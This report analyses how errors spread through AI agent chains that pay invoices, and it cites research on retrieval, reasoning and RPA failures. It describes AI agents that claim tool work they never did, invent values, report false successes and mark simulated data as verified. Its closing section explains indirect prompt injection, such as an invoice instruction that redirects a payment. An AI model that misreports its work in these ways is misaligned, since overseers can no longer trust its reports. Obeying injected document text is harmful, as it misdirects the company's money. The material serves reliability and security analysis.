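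Part of that fall probably comes from the choice of models. Each model's average matches the average for one position, which implies that GPT-5.3 always wrote first and LLaMA-3-70B, the model with the lowest scores, always wrote last in the three-model chains. In a separate test that varied the order, chains ending with GPT-5.3 finished at 0.326 and 0.338. GPT-5.3 averaged 0.418 when it wrote first, so revising earlier answers seems to help, but by less than the headline result suggests.

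The chains also lost correct information. Factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769 over three models. The researchers tracked individual claims from one model to the next. The next model corrected 35.2% of them, weakened 19.4%, left 21.3% as unsupported as before and made 7.3% worse. Another 11.4% disappeared, and 3.8% were correct until the next model distorted or removed them. Deleting a claim can improve the hallucination score, but a payment process might need the deleted claim, such as the contract's date.

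These models could also correct claims about photosynthesis from memory, which a reviewer of a private contract price could not do.

Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, counted corrections more directly, using 673 multiple-choice questions. A planner proposed an answer, an executor saw that answer and worked through the question, and a critic reviewed the result. Barrak counted a repair when a role turned a wrong answer into a right one, and a harm when it did the reverse. If the final answer was wrong, Barrak attributed the error to the earliest stage whose mistake had survived.

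Repairs outnumbered harms for every model in both later roles. A Claude Sonnet model was the best executor, with a repair rate of 10.0% and a harm rate of 0.25%. The other repair rates ranged from 1.3% to 5.2%, and the highest harm rate was 1.9%. Most errors that remained at the end started with the planner.

In Barrak's totals, the number of wrong answers also depends a lot on which model does the reviewing. The table gives the counts for the chains where GPT-4o was the planner.

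| Questions | GPT-4o's plan (average) | Final answer, GPT-4o in all three roles | Final answer, Claude as executor and Gemini as critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming (127) | 14 | 14 | 1 |
| Logic (283) | 81 | 81 | 55 |
| Standardised exams (263) | 107 | 60 | 24 |

On two of the three sets, GPT-4o's review of its own work did not reduce the number of wrong answers. The mixed team did much better, but Gemini 2.5 Pro alone got only 1, 44 and 20 questions wrong, so the improvement may have come mostly from a stronger model answering the questions again. Answering again works when the reviewer has the whole question, but a stronger model given the same invoice and old contract will also calculate €12,000.

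Barrak also compared a plain handoff with a structured one, which validated each output and passed it on in a consistent format. The structured handoff's effect on accuracy ranged from a loss of 2.3 percentage points to a gain of 36.2. Fixed fields can therefore help the next stage if they include the information it needs. The tests used 2024 and 2025 models answering multiple-choice questions, so the exact rates are a poor guide to payments.

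### Errors that begin in the reasoning model

Better retrieval would fix the €12,000 order, but the reasoning model can also get the payment wrong even when it has the new contract. *Beyond Fluency*, a position paper by the Google engineers Sinha, Das and colleagues (2026), sorts such errors by the stage at which they arise. It offers no new measurements, but its categories fit cases that other researchers have recorded.

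The reasoning model can rely on its training instead of the retrieved evidence. This is unlikely with a private price, but a payment can also depend on public facts such as a tax rate. If the rate changed recently, the model may apply the old rate it learned in training, even though the retrieved notice gives the new one.

A model can also misread a condition. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), which collects more than 3,100 agent runs, describes an agent that had to change the permissions on a set of files "except those of mine" but changed them all. Similarly, if the new contract sets a price of €10 for goods delivered from 1 July, a model that looks at the order date instead of the delivery date can reject the right price.

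Sometimes a model finds the right evidence and then abandons it. Zhang and colleagues describe an agent that reconstructed the correct timestamps for a live broadcast and used them in its next call. But it then redefined where the opening segment ended and picked the wrong comment. Another agent had to choose one of two topics but merged them.

A model may also report work it has not done. In Gurram's tests, agents sometimes described tool results when no tool had run. This happened in 0–42.5% of runs, depending on the model. The test software was largely responsible, because it let a model write a tool call and a final answer in the same reply, then ended the run before making the call. But the same risk exists in any process that relies on a model's account of its own work. If the reasoning model writes "checked against the current contract", only the orchestrator's log can show whether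 a search took place.

Finally, a model may invent an answer when none exists. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that had to retrieve a product detail the website did not have, so it made up a plausible value and carried on. Lin and colleagues tested more generally whether agents would investigate a request, find that it should not go ahead, and stop. The agents did so in 34–73% of cases.

The order format can encourage this error. If it allows only a payee, an amount and an account, a model that finds no current price still has to enter an amount, and it can take the one on the invoice.

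## How the action layer carries out orders, and how it fails

The €12,000 order now goes to the bot, which cannot detect that the price is outdated. The bot can also introduce execution faults, even when the order is right.

### From the queue to the confirmation

The orchestrator first puts the order in a work queue, a list of jobs waiting for a bot. According to UiPath's *Queue Item Statuses*, a job is "New" when it enters the queue and "In Progress" once a bot has taken it. If all goes well, it ends as "Successful".

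The bot logs in to the accounting system with its own credentials, which determine what it can access. Its script identifies each field and button by a selector, a short description such as the element's internal name in the page's code. The bot uses these selectors to fill in and submit the order, then waits for a confirmation page and reports the job's status to the orchestrator.

A script cannot add a check for a problem its developers did not foresee, so Schulz and colleagues had to think of every check in their script for fetching breast-scan reports. The script read patients' names from a spreadsheet, logged in to the laboratory's portal once for the whole batch and searched for each name. Because the portal's document titles were unreliable, it also read each document to exclude letters about upcoming operations. It had four ways of saving a report as a file and tried them in turn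 until one worked. It then updated the patient's status in the spreadsheet.

### Business exceptions and system exceptions

A bot that cannot finish a job signals the problem by raising an exception. A business exception means that the data broke a rule, while a system exception, which UiPath calls an application exception, means that the software failed.

UiPath's *Business Exception vs Application Exception* gives the example of a bot that copies employees' phone numbers into a financial application. The failure is a system exception if the application freezes and the bot cannot find the field, and a business exception if the field rejects a number because it is incomplete.

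If the company has turned on automatic retries, UiPath's orchestrator retries a job after a system exception, because the application may have recovered. By default, it does not retry after a business exception, because the same incomplete number would fail again until a person corrected it.

The €12,000 order causes neither, because the accounting system is working and the amount has a valid format. The script would raise a business exception only if it had a rule that the order breaks, such as an up-to-date maximum price for the part.

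### A wrong order, carried out well

A bot enters whatever it receives, so it can quickly repeat a mistake many times. A clerk entering several invoices from the same supplier might remember the price cut and stop, but a bot treats each order as a separate job.

If 50 invoices like this one were queued, each with an order based on the old contract, one bot could pay them all in under 14 minutes and overpay by a total of €100,000. This assumes about 16 seconds per job, the speed of the script that fetched the scan reports. The bot's error rate would still be zero because every payment would match its order.

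### Changed screens and half-finished jobs

Bots have often been much less reliable than this in practice. In *Automating the Enterprise with Foundation Models*, Wornow, Narayan and colleagues (2024) interviewed managers at a hospital and a large company about their RPA projects. The company took 12 months to deploy an invoice bot, which was only 60% accurate at first and took another six months to reach 95%. Five employees working with the bot could do what had previously taken 20. But a wrongly processed invoice could cost tens of thousands of dollars, so the company assigned the equivalent of two full-time employees to monitor the bot.

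The hospital needed about 18 months. Quarterly updates to its patient-record system and constant changes to insurers' websites kept breaking the bot, until the hospital built a direct software connection for it. Neither organisation extended RPA to more workflows. These are only two cases, from a paper that proposes replacing RPA with models, so they do not show how common the problems were.

A changed screen does the least harm when it stops the bot. If a redesign removes the submit button, for example, the selector finds nothing and the bot raises a system exception. The harm is greater when the selector finds the wrong element. In the scan-report study, the portal displayed documents in frames, which are separate panels within a page. The script sometimes chose the largest frame when the report was in another one, or read a frame that was still loading. Over two rounds, it collected five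 documents it should have left out. The developers first suspected the screen size on the cloud server and found the cause only when they analysed the logs.

A bot can also stop partway through a task. Paying an invoice may take several steps, such as recording the invoice, approving it and releasing the money. If the accounting system crashes after the first step, the invoice is in the ledger but unpaid. A retry that starts from the beginning may record it again.

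*LegacyWorld* (Reintjes, Chand and colleagues, 2026) calls the property that prevents this atomicity. An atomic run either completes the job correctly or fails without leaving unintended changes. After a clean failure, someone only has to run the job again, whereas a half-finished job requires them to first find and repair the changes the bot made.

### How a timeout pays the invoice twice

A bot waits a limited time for a payment to be confirmed, then reports a timeout, which does not establish whether the payment went through. *RetryBench* (2026) distinguishes three possibilities: the request failed before it took effect, it is still running, or it has finished but a later search does not show it yet. Submitting again is right in the first case but creates a duplicate in the other two.

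Automatic retries treat all three alike. In the invoice example, the sequence could be:

| Time | Event | Status in the orchestrator |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | The bot submits the €12,000 payment | In Progress |
| 10:00:05 | The accounting system makes the payment, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives | In Progress |
| 10:00:30 | The bot stops waiting and reports a system exception | Retried, with a new job in the queue |
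| 10:01:00 | A bot takes the new job and submits the same payment | In Progress |
| 10:01:05 | The accounting system makes the second payment and returns a confirmation | Successful |

The manufacturer has now paid €24,000 for goods worth €10,000, unless the accounting system rejects the repeated invoice number. The wrong price accounts for €2,000 of the loss and the duplicate payment for €12,000. The orchestrator's record shows a failed attempt followed by a successful one, just as it would after a harmless retry.

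The bot could search the ledger before resubmitting, but this works only if the first payment already appears there. Li (2026) proves in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* that such a search cannot prevent every duplicate when there is no known limit on how late a request can take effect. Let *T* be the longest time the bot takes to resubmit after a timeout, and *λ* the delay before a completed payment shows up in a search. If the first payment goes through more than *T* + *λ* after the timeout, the bot will find nothing and pay again. Until the first payment shows up, the search results are the same as if it had failed, so a more careful search would not help. The proof assumes that the receiving system cannot recognise a repeated request. Using a system that can is the main way to prevent duplicates.

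Li also tested nine recent models on simulated services for billing, email and similar tasks, with instructions to perform every action exactly once. The six strongest models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, duplicated actions at very different rates depending on the fault.

| What happened to the first request | Runs with a duplicate |
|---|---|
| It took effect, but the confirmation was lost | 0.5% |
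| It was still in progress and took effect 90 seconds later | 56% |
| The network delivered it twice | 74% |

In the first case, the models usually checked for the effect of their request, found it and did not resubmit. In the second, they checked too early. In the third, they received an ordinary success message, so nothing prompted them to check.

Surprisingly, the duplicate rate was lower for actions whose results the models could not look up: 13%, compared with 28–31% for comparable actions whose results they could. The models tended to trust an empty search result, but when they could not search, they usually asked a simulated human operator, who knew what had happened.

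In a separate test that was closer to the invoice example, software beneath the model retried requests that timed out before the model received any error. The share of runs in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. A better reasoning model cannot prevent the duplicate payment, because it goes out before the model receives an error.

### Failures reported as successes

The agents in Li's main experiment reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs that produced a duplicate. A script's "Successful" status can be similarly false, because it means only that the script reached the point where its developer programmed it to report success.

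Suppose the reasoning model has ordered the correct €10,000 payment. The bot presses submit, but the accounting system saves the payment as a draft because a required tax code is missing. The bot treats any new page as a confirmation, so it reports success. When the supplier sends a reminder, the reasoning model reads that report and replies that the money is on its way.

The accounting system displayed the right message, the bot followed its script, and the model's conclusion was reasonable given the status it received. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) therefore argues that developers should test the whole path from agent to tool, not each component separately. Direct software connections have the same problem. *SHIELDA* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of 36 kinds of failure in agent workflows, cites a photo service that accepted an invalid web address and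 returned "200 OK", the standard code for success.

As the replayed e-commerce workflows showed, models handle a visible failure better than a plausible wrong value. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) introduced single faults into 24 simulated tasks, such as booking travel and trading shares. Six models treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of runs when the tool returned an error, but in 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. The models also reported problems in 26.8% of comparable runs where the call had succeeded, so some of the 58.8% may not be real detections. Models that reason at length before answering noticed fewer faults than models from the same family that don't, by 9.3 percentage points on average.

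Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, found an even sharper divide in what a model tells the user. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash tool results that did not contain the requested value, and counted a reply as dishonest if the model supplied a value anyway or invented a reason for withholding it. None of the replies were dishonest when the tool's status was "error", but 45.3% were when the status was "ok" and the tool had blacked out the value.

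The two studies had different results on whether instructions help. Kraishan told two models to check after every call whether the result was what they expected, but the models noticed no more faults than before. Sethi and colleagues required the model to write "OK" or "FAILED" before answering, which reduced dishonest replies from 14.1% to 0.87%. The results may differ because of the evidence available. A blacked-out value is visibly unusable, so a model that has to classify it will usually get it right. Nothing marks a plausible wrong value or a false "Successful" as wrong. Finding the unpaid invoice requires reading the payment record in the accounting system instead of the bot's report.

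### Bots compared with computer-use agents

A computer-use agent replaces the script with a model that selects where to click and what to type based on what is on the screen. The agent can often find a button that has moved, but its actions vary between runs, and the split was meant to remove that variation from the last step.

*Are LLM Agents the New RPA?* (Průcha, Matoušková and Strnad, 2025) compared a UiPath bot with Anthropic's computer-use agent, running Claude Sonnet 4, on standard practice tasks for RPA developers. Each system attempted two of the tasks ten times.

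| Task | Bot | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Watch a share price and report when it falls below $70 | 10 of 10, in 54 seconds | 9 of 10, in 110 seconds |
| Extract the details of four invoices | 10 of 10, in 20 seconds | 6 of 10, in 203 seconds |

Ten runs are too few to rule out chance, even for the second task. The agent took much less work to set up, at about 15 minutes for the invoice task compared with about four hours for the bot.

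In a third task, the fields of a web form changed position every round. The bot succeeded ten times out of ten, so a script can handle moving fields if its developer expects them to move. The agent's software kept freezing, so the researchers ran it only once, but it found the right fields before the freezes.

The scan-report study is larger, with 69 patients processed twice, a week apart. The script decided correctly on 98.90% of documents and the agent on 96.49%. The script took 16 seconds per patient and the agent 207. The agent missed five reports in the first round but none in the second, although the patients and criteria were the same. These results favour the script, but the agent used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and already outdated model. The portal's layout also never changed, so the study did not test the main advantage claimed for agents, which is that they can adapt to such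 changes.

Newer models do complete difficult office tasks, though not always safely. Reintjes and colleagues tested six agents on 28 Windows workflows, many of them in old medical and accounting software. Each agent attempted each workflow once, with step-by-step instructions written by experts. The researchers then inspected the files and databases instead of relying on the agents' reports.

| Model | Completed correctly | Failed without damage | Reported success, but result was wrong | Failed and left unwanted changes |
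|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 12 | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 2 | 24 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | 27 | 0 | 0 |

In one of the false successes, an agent created a new patient record and reported success, but saved the insurance number as 4212505 instead of 1234567890. For payments, three such errors in 28 jobs would be far too many. GPT-5.4 caused no damage but did almost no work.

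A single success is also weak evidence that the next run will succeed. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran an agent based on GPT-5 ten times on each of a set of desktop tasks. It succeeded at least once on about 78% of the tasks, but all ten times on only about 36%. Cosmetic changes to the screen made some agents less consistent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 61.2% of tasks in all three runs when the screen was unchanged, and 55.7% when two of the three runs had an altered screen.

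Larger disturbances do more harm. In *RealGUINoise*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested seven agents on web and mobile tasks with 42 kinds of disturbance, including pop-ups, delays and inconsistent labels. The share of tasks an agent completed in at least one of three attempts fell by between 13.8% and 78.6%, relative to its result on clean screens. Six of the agents used GPT-5.5 and one used Claude Opus 4.8, so much of that range probably comes from the software around the model. The benchmark included no conventional bots, which might have done even worse on screens their developers had not anticipated. *Autonomous Intelligent Agents for Natural-Language-Driven Web Execution with Integrated Security Assurance* (2026) reports that a model-driven web-testing system recovered from 67% of errors that would have stopped a fixed script.

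Some systems let an agent type commands instead of working through the screen. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) compared agents that typed commands with agents that used a browser, on 729 tasks in three business applications. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, both completed about 72% of the tasks, but the agent that typed commands took 53 seconds per task, compared with 123 for the browser agent, and cost about a sixth as much.

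For a payment form that rarely changes, the evidence favours a script. A model can still write and repair it, as Dines suggests. *Agentic Compilation* (2026) describes a system in which a model writes the workflow once and a fixed program then runs it without the model. The company can test that workflow before using it to handle any money, but must retest it each time the model repairs it.

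## How errors add up across the whole chain

Each stage fails at its own rate, but the company is affected by the failures that reach the end of the chain. The usual method of estimating how many do is simple but slightly inaccurate.

### Multiplying success rates

Suppose retrieval is right for 97% of invoices, the reasoning model is right for 98%, and the bot correctly carries out every order it receives. Multiplying the three success rates gives

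0.97 × 0.98 × 1 = 0.9506,

so about 494 of every 10,000 payments would be wrong. The same rule lies behind a common warning about long processes. If each of ten steps succeeds 95% of the time, all ten succeed together only 60% of the time.

This calculation assumes that errors are independent, so that a retrieval error makes a reasoning error neither more nor less likely. In practice, one badly scanned contract may cause both. The number of wrong payments would be 300 if every reasoning error fell on an invoice whose retrieval had failed, and 500 if the two never coincided.

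The product also doesn't account for later stages correcting earlier errors. A reasoning model that detects the old contract's date and requests a newer version can still order the right payment, but the product counts that invoice as a failure.

Finally, the product doesn't reflect how harmful each failure is. Overpaying by €2,000 and paying a €10,000 invoice twice each count as one wrong payment.

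### Error rates and pass-through rates

A better calculation tracks how many errors pass through each handoff. It needs an error rate for each stage and a pass-through rate for each handoff. The illustrative numbers below are for 10,000 invoices.

| Step | Calculation | Invoices |
|---|---|---|
| The search returns a wrong price | 3% of 10,000 | 300 |
| The reasoning model adopts it | 90% of 300 | 270 |
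| The other invoices | 10,000 − 270 | 9,730 |
| The reasoning model makes an error of its own | 2% of 9,730 | 195 |
| Wrong orders, all of which the bot executes | 270 + 195 | 465 |

Let *r* be the retrieval error rate, *p* the pass-through rate and *m* the reasoning error rate in the remaining cases. The share of wrong actions is then

*r* × *p* + (1 − *r* × *p*) × *m* = 0.027 + 0.973 × 0.02 = 4.65%.

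The bot's pass-through rate is 100% because every order in the example is well formed. If the bot also mishandled 1% of the correct orders, the total would rise to about 560.

The 90% is an assumption, but a plausible one, given how readily the models in Ahmed's tests adopted a document's answer when they did not know it themselves. The total changes with the pass-through rate as follows:

| Pass-through rate | Wrong actions in 10,000 |
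|---|---|
| 0% | 200 |
| 50% | 347 |
| 90% | 465 |
| 100% | 494 |

The last row matches the product of the success rates, so using that product amounts to assuming that no stage corrects anything. The product is a good approximation for a short chain with a high pass-through rate. Its main weakness is that it doesn't show where an improvement would help. Halving either the retrieval error rate or the pass-through rate (for instance, with a check at the handoff) reduces the total from 465 to 332, while halving the reasoning errors reduces it only to 367.

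An average pass-through rate can also hide two different kinds of error. Suppose 30 of the 300 failed searches return nothing, which the model reports each time, and the other 270 return an old contract, which the model treats as current. The average is again 90%. If the company then changes its search to always return the nearest match, the 30 empty results may become 30 more old contracts. The retrieval error rate would stay at 3%, but wrong payments would rise to 494.

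### Longer chains

Correction matters more as a chain gets longer. Suppose every stage introduces errors in 2% of the cases that reach it correct. If no stage corrects anything, 64% of cases are wrong after 50 stages, and the share keeps climbing towards 100%. If each stage passes on 90% of the errors it receives and corrects the rest, the share levels off at about 17%, where stages remove errors as fast as they add them. If each stage passes on only 50%, the share levels off at about 4%.

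Fan, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Information Fidelity in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, analysed a related case, an agent that makes a series of tool calls. They prove that, under their model's assumptions, total distortion grows in proportion to the number of calls rather than exponentially. They estimate that returning to the source material about every nine steps is enough to control it. They measure distortion by checking individual facts and similarity of meaning, which shows how far a text has drifted but not whether a payment is right.

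### Grouped errors and unequal losses

The 465 expected wrong payments may come in clusters rather than at a steady rate of about 5 in every 100, because one superseded contract affects every invoice for the part it covers. The 300 wrong retrievals could come from only six contracts with 50 invoices each, so the company might see no errors for weeks and then 50 in an afternoon. A small sample of payments could easily miss the problem.

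Some errors also cost more than others. If each of the 270 payments based on an old contract is €2,000 too high, the company loses €540,000. It would lose the same amount from 54 duplicate payments of €10,000 each. Ranking problems by frequency would put the duplicates far down the list, so the company should multiply each error rate by the average loss before deciding what to fix.

### Errors as a contagion

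*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the mathematics of epidemics, treating a false claim as an infection that spreads through the messages agents read. An agent counts as infected if its output states the claim or relies on it, but not if it mentions the claim only to reject it.

Let *s*ᵢ be the probability that agent *i* is infected in the current round, and δ the probability that an infected agent recovers. In the next round,

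new *s*ᵢ = (1 − δ) × *s*ᵢ + (1 − *s*ᵢ) × *f*ᵢ.

The first part covers agents that stay infected, and the second covers new infections. The term *f*ᵢ is the probability that at least one incoming message infects the agent. If each message from an infected agent has probability β of infecting the recipient, two such messages give *f*ᵢ = 1 − (1 − β)², which is 75% when β is 0.5.

While few agents are infected, the equation is almost linear, and the infection grows if

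β × ρ > δ.

Here ρ is the spectral radius of the network's table of connections, a number that reflects how much messages circulate. It is 4 for five agents that all read one another, and 0 for a one-way chain, in which no message ever comes back. The researchers fitted β and δ to experiments with five agents:

| Arrangement | β | δ | ρ | Agents infected at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All agents read one another | 0.37 | 0.025 | 4 | 98% |
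| Four agents around a hub | 0.67 | 0 | 2 | 100% |
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 92% |

The chain does not meet the growth condition, yet 92% of its agents ended up infected. The condition describes whether an infection keeps growing as it circulates, but an error can reach the end of a chain in a single pass. For the invoice, whether a wrong price reaches the end therefore depends on the pass-through rate at each handoff. The growth condition would matter if the reasoning model could send questions back to the retrieval agent. Two stages that read each other's output have a ρ of 1, so a wrong price would tend to persist if the stages passed it on more readily than they recovered from it (β > δ).

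The 0.92 figure measures how reliably agents copy text, not how often they accept a wrong price, so it is unsuitable as the pass-through rate in the invoice calculation. The researchers fitted it to 20 trials in which agents passed along a random codeword. The codeword had no meaning, so the agents had no reason to doubt it. When the researchers fitted the same model to records of simulated attacks, β was 0.985 for a chain built with the LangChain framework and 0.593 for one built with MetaGPT.

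A separate experiment is closer to the case of the superseded contract. The researchers planted a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source in the first agent's standing instructions. In chains of four agents, the notice spread to an average of 89% of the agents in LangChain and 100% in MetaGPT, even though the last agent in each chain was a reviewer. But models tend to give standing instructions more weight than documents. When the researchers put a false claim into an ordinary message, without persuasive framing, it reached the final output in 0–3% of LangChain runs and 5–47% of MetaGPT runs, depending on the task.

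The pass-through rate therefore depends heavily on how an error reaches the model. For a signed contract from the company's own files, the rate is probably closer to the high end of these results than the low end, because little about such a document suggests that it is wrong.

How far an error spreads also depends on where it enters. In a LangGraph team with one supervisor, an error planted in the supervisor spread to every agent, while one planted in a worker spread to 9.7% of them. A chain has no supervisor, but an error in its first stage can reach every later stage.

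Xie and colleagues call their growth condition a heuristic for early analysis, "not a deployment guarantee". But their model does identify a useful target. When they screened messages between agents in one LangGraph setting, the fitted β fell from 0.42 to 0.07, and the share of infected agents fell from 80% to 18%.

### Predicting the chain from its parts

A company could measure each stage separately and then calculate how the whole chain will respond to an error. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, using a method called REPA. They ran each question twice, once normally and once with an error inserted, changing nothing else. A language model then compared the two runs at each agent's input and output and gave a separate score for how much they differed on each of four kinds of error, such as false facts and irrelevant material.

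From these scores, REPA estimates how strongly errors in the source material and in earlier agents' messages show up in each agent's input, and how strongly the agent's output changes in response. Both estimates are tables of numbers, because one kind of error can turn into another. For example, an irrelevant passage may lead to a false statement.

REPA multiplies these effects along each path through the workflow, then adds the results across paths. For a single kind of error on a single path, if 80% of a disturbance reaches an agent's input and the agent passes on half of that, 40% of the original disturbance reaches the output. These numbers resemble pass-through rates, but they measure how much the text changes, not whether an agent adopts a particular error.

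The researchers tested REPA on questions they had not used for fitting. They ranked the test conditions by predicted and by measured response, then compared the two rankings using the Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. REPA averaged 0.84 across three models. Direct regression, which predicts the final output from the inserted error without using the steps between, averaged 0.47.

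REPA was much less impressive at predicting the size of the response, with an average error of 0.22–0.24, compared with 0.25–0.26 for direct regression. A company could reasonably use such a method to decide which of several workflows is most sensitive to bad documents, but not to forecast a figure such as 465 wrong payments. The scores measure responses to inserted errors, not probabilities of failure.

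In the same experiments, false material did much more damage when agents shared it. Accuracy fell by an average of 16–27 percentage points, depending on the model, when every agent that read the shared input received the same false material, but by about 2–4 points when only one agent received it. Some of the workflows used voting or debate, so other agents could outweigh the one that was misled. A payment chain has no such vote, and adding a second model to review the order does not create one if that model relies on the same outdated contract.

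REPA can also help locate a fault. The researchers disabled one agent's function and tried to identify that agent. Checking for unusual local changes identified the right agent 43% of the time, while REPA, which subtracts the effects inherited from earlier agents, did so 77% of the time. In the invoice chain, the reasoning model's order would look wrong under both methods, but only REPA would account for the error already in the model's input.

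### The 17-fold figure

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025, since revised) reports that independent teams of agents amplify errors 17.2 times and teams with a central coordinator 4.4 times, though neither figure applies to the invoice chain.

"Independent" here means that several agents work on a task in parallel without communicating, and the system then joins their outputs without comparing them. In a chain, by contrast, each stage depends on the one before it.

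The researchers estimated the 17-fold figure from the tokens in each run's records, as a measure of the extra work that coordination failures cause. It does not mean that these teams made 17 times as many mistakes. The difference in failure rates was much smaller. Independent teams failed 63.0% of tasks and single agents failed 53.4%, a ratio of 1.18. Teams with a central coordinator failed 53.7%, almost the same as single agents.

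The study covered 260 combinations of model, task set and team design. A regression based on the models' ability, the tasks and the measured coordination explained about 37% of the variance in success in held-out combinations. The amplification figure did not predict success to a statistically significant degree after controlling for the other factors. The regression was better at choosing between designs, and picked the best one for 87% of the held-out combinations.

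The results on sequential work are more relevant to a chain. In one set of tasks, agents had to craft objects in Minecraft. A single agent could make a diorite wall by looking up the recipe, moving the material and crafting the wall. A coordinated team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall, although only the third job was necessary. Single agents succeeded in 56.8% of these tasks, compared with 17.0–34.6% for the four team designs.

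Teams did much better on financial analysis, where agents could study company filings, news and operations separately. With a central coordinator, success rose from 34.9% to 63.1%. An invoice chain that looks up a price, calculates an amount and pays it is closer to the Minecraft tasks, because each step needs the result of the one before. However, the teams shared a fixed token budget, and messages between agents used part of it. An invoice chain with short, structured handoffs would use fewer tokens on messages.

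### What kind of failure, and where it began

The arithmetic does not distinguish between types of error. The most widely used list of types is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. According to Xie and colleagues, it draws on more than 1,600 recorded runs and sorts 14 types of failure into three groups.

| Group | Example of a type | How it could look in the invoice chain |
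|---|---|---|
| System design | An agent disobeys the task specification | The model orders a payment although its instructions say to hold invoices that have no current contract |
| Misalignment between agents | An agent fails to ask for clarification | The model receives a price without a date and does not ask for one |
| Task verification | Verification is missing or incomplete | A reviewer compares the order with the invoice but not with the contract |

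The €12,000 payment fits best in the last group. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar case in a pipeline that estimated probabilities. The later stages committed to a confident estimate without checking that the earlier ones had supplied substantive evidence.

MAST fits some chains better than others. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that the runs behind MAST came from systems whose agents shared an orchestrator and a workspace. Some MAST failure types, such as losing the conversation history, do not arise in the same way when each agent keeps its own context, as the stages of a payment chain may do.

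A more serious limitation is that a label describes the symptom, not the origin. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced 95 failed runs to the earliest fault that led to each failure. They assigned the MAST label "incorrect verification" to 44 of them. Those 44 runs began with 16 wrong decisions, 16 fabrications, 6 corrupted handoffs, 4 misread observations and 2 defective task descriptions. Telling the reviewer to be more careful would not show it whether to check a source, an earlier calculation or the task itself.

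In runs from the larger of the two collections, the fault typically entered less than a fifth of the way through. Across all 95 runs, it typically passed through five recorded steps before the failure became visible. Most often, one agent formed a mistaken belief and passed it to another in a message, and the belief then shaped an action.

In 68 of the runs, evidence in the record contradicted the error before the failure, but agents acted on that evidence in only 7. Sometimes an agent acknowledged the problem and carried on. One verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. In 34 runs, an agent or the system responded, usually by retrying or making a new plan, but none of these responses fully removed the error. The new plan typically changed the next action but kept the belief behind it.

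These figures cannot be used as pass-through rates, because the researchers studied only failed runs and so left out those in which an agent caught the error and went on to succeed. In the chains that Jamshidi and colleagues studied, models later in the chain did correct some errors, at least on subjects they knew about. A Claude model also traced the errors behind these figures, and the researchers have not yet compared its work with a full set of human annotations. In the runs where humans had labelled the decisive step, the model's choice of origin was within one step of it 59% of the time.

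In 26 of the 95 runs, a second, unrelated fault also contributed to the failure, so fixing the first fault alone might not have prevented it. The same can happen with an invoice if the search returns the old contract and the model also misreads the quantity.

### From answers to actions

Most of these findings concern answers rather than actions. The agents in the contagion and REPA experiments and in Jamshidi's chains produced text. Wang and colleagues traced 95 runs of question answering and programming in closed test environments, and in 92 of them no action reached a shared or outside system.

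The study by Kim and colleagues is the main exception. Four of its six task sets required actions, such as repairing software or doing common office work, though again in test environments. On the office tasks, the team designs ranged from 11% worse than a single agent to 6% better. But these scores show only whether a task succeeded, so they do not distinguish a run that stopped safely from one that changed the wrong record.

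A bot acts on a wrong answer that a person could have questioned first. None of these studies measured the handoff from answer to action in a real payment system.

A company can estimate the rates for its own chain with the paired runs used in REPA. In a test copy of the accounting system, it would process each of 100 invoices twice, once with the current contract and once with an old one, and compare the payments. If the old price determined the payment in 90 of the 100 pairs, the true pass-through rate would probably lie between about 83% and 94%. With the other rates unchanged, that range would mean 444–476 wrong actions in 10,000.

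The retrieval error rate deserves more effort to measure. If the company knows only that it is between 1% and 5%, the total could be anywhere from 288 to 641. To narrow that range, someone has to sample real searches and look up which contract was in force for each one.

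## How hostile instructions in documents can reach the action layer

A company can estimate its rate of honest errors from a sample, but it can't do the same for attacks. A chain that mishandles one wording in a thousand will rarely go wrong on ordinary invoices, but an attacker can search for that wording and use it every time.

An attacker can use prompt injection, such as an instruction in an invoice to redirect the payment, without logging in to the manufacturer's accounting system. The chain passes the invoice's text to a model that writes payment orders, and a bot carries them out.

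### Why a model can obey a document

The US standards institute NIST calls this threat agent hijacking. It is an indirect form of prompt injection, because the attacker has no access to the AI system and only writes something the system later processes.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with the older problem of SQL injection. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a field on a web page, and the database runs it. Developers can prevent this by sending their command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. Language models have no such separation. The developer's instructions and documents such as invoices and contracts reach the model as one sequence of tokens, and the model predicts what comes next.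 David C therefore thinks that prompt injection may never be fully fixed, and that designers should limit the damage a successful attack can do.

Developers can make attacks harder by training models to prioritize the developer's instructions or by marking outside text as data. David C is wary of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can keep rewording an instruction. He also warns against any product whose maker claims it stops prompt injection.

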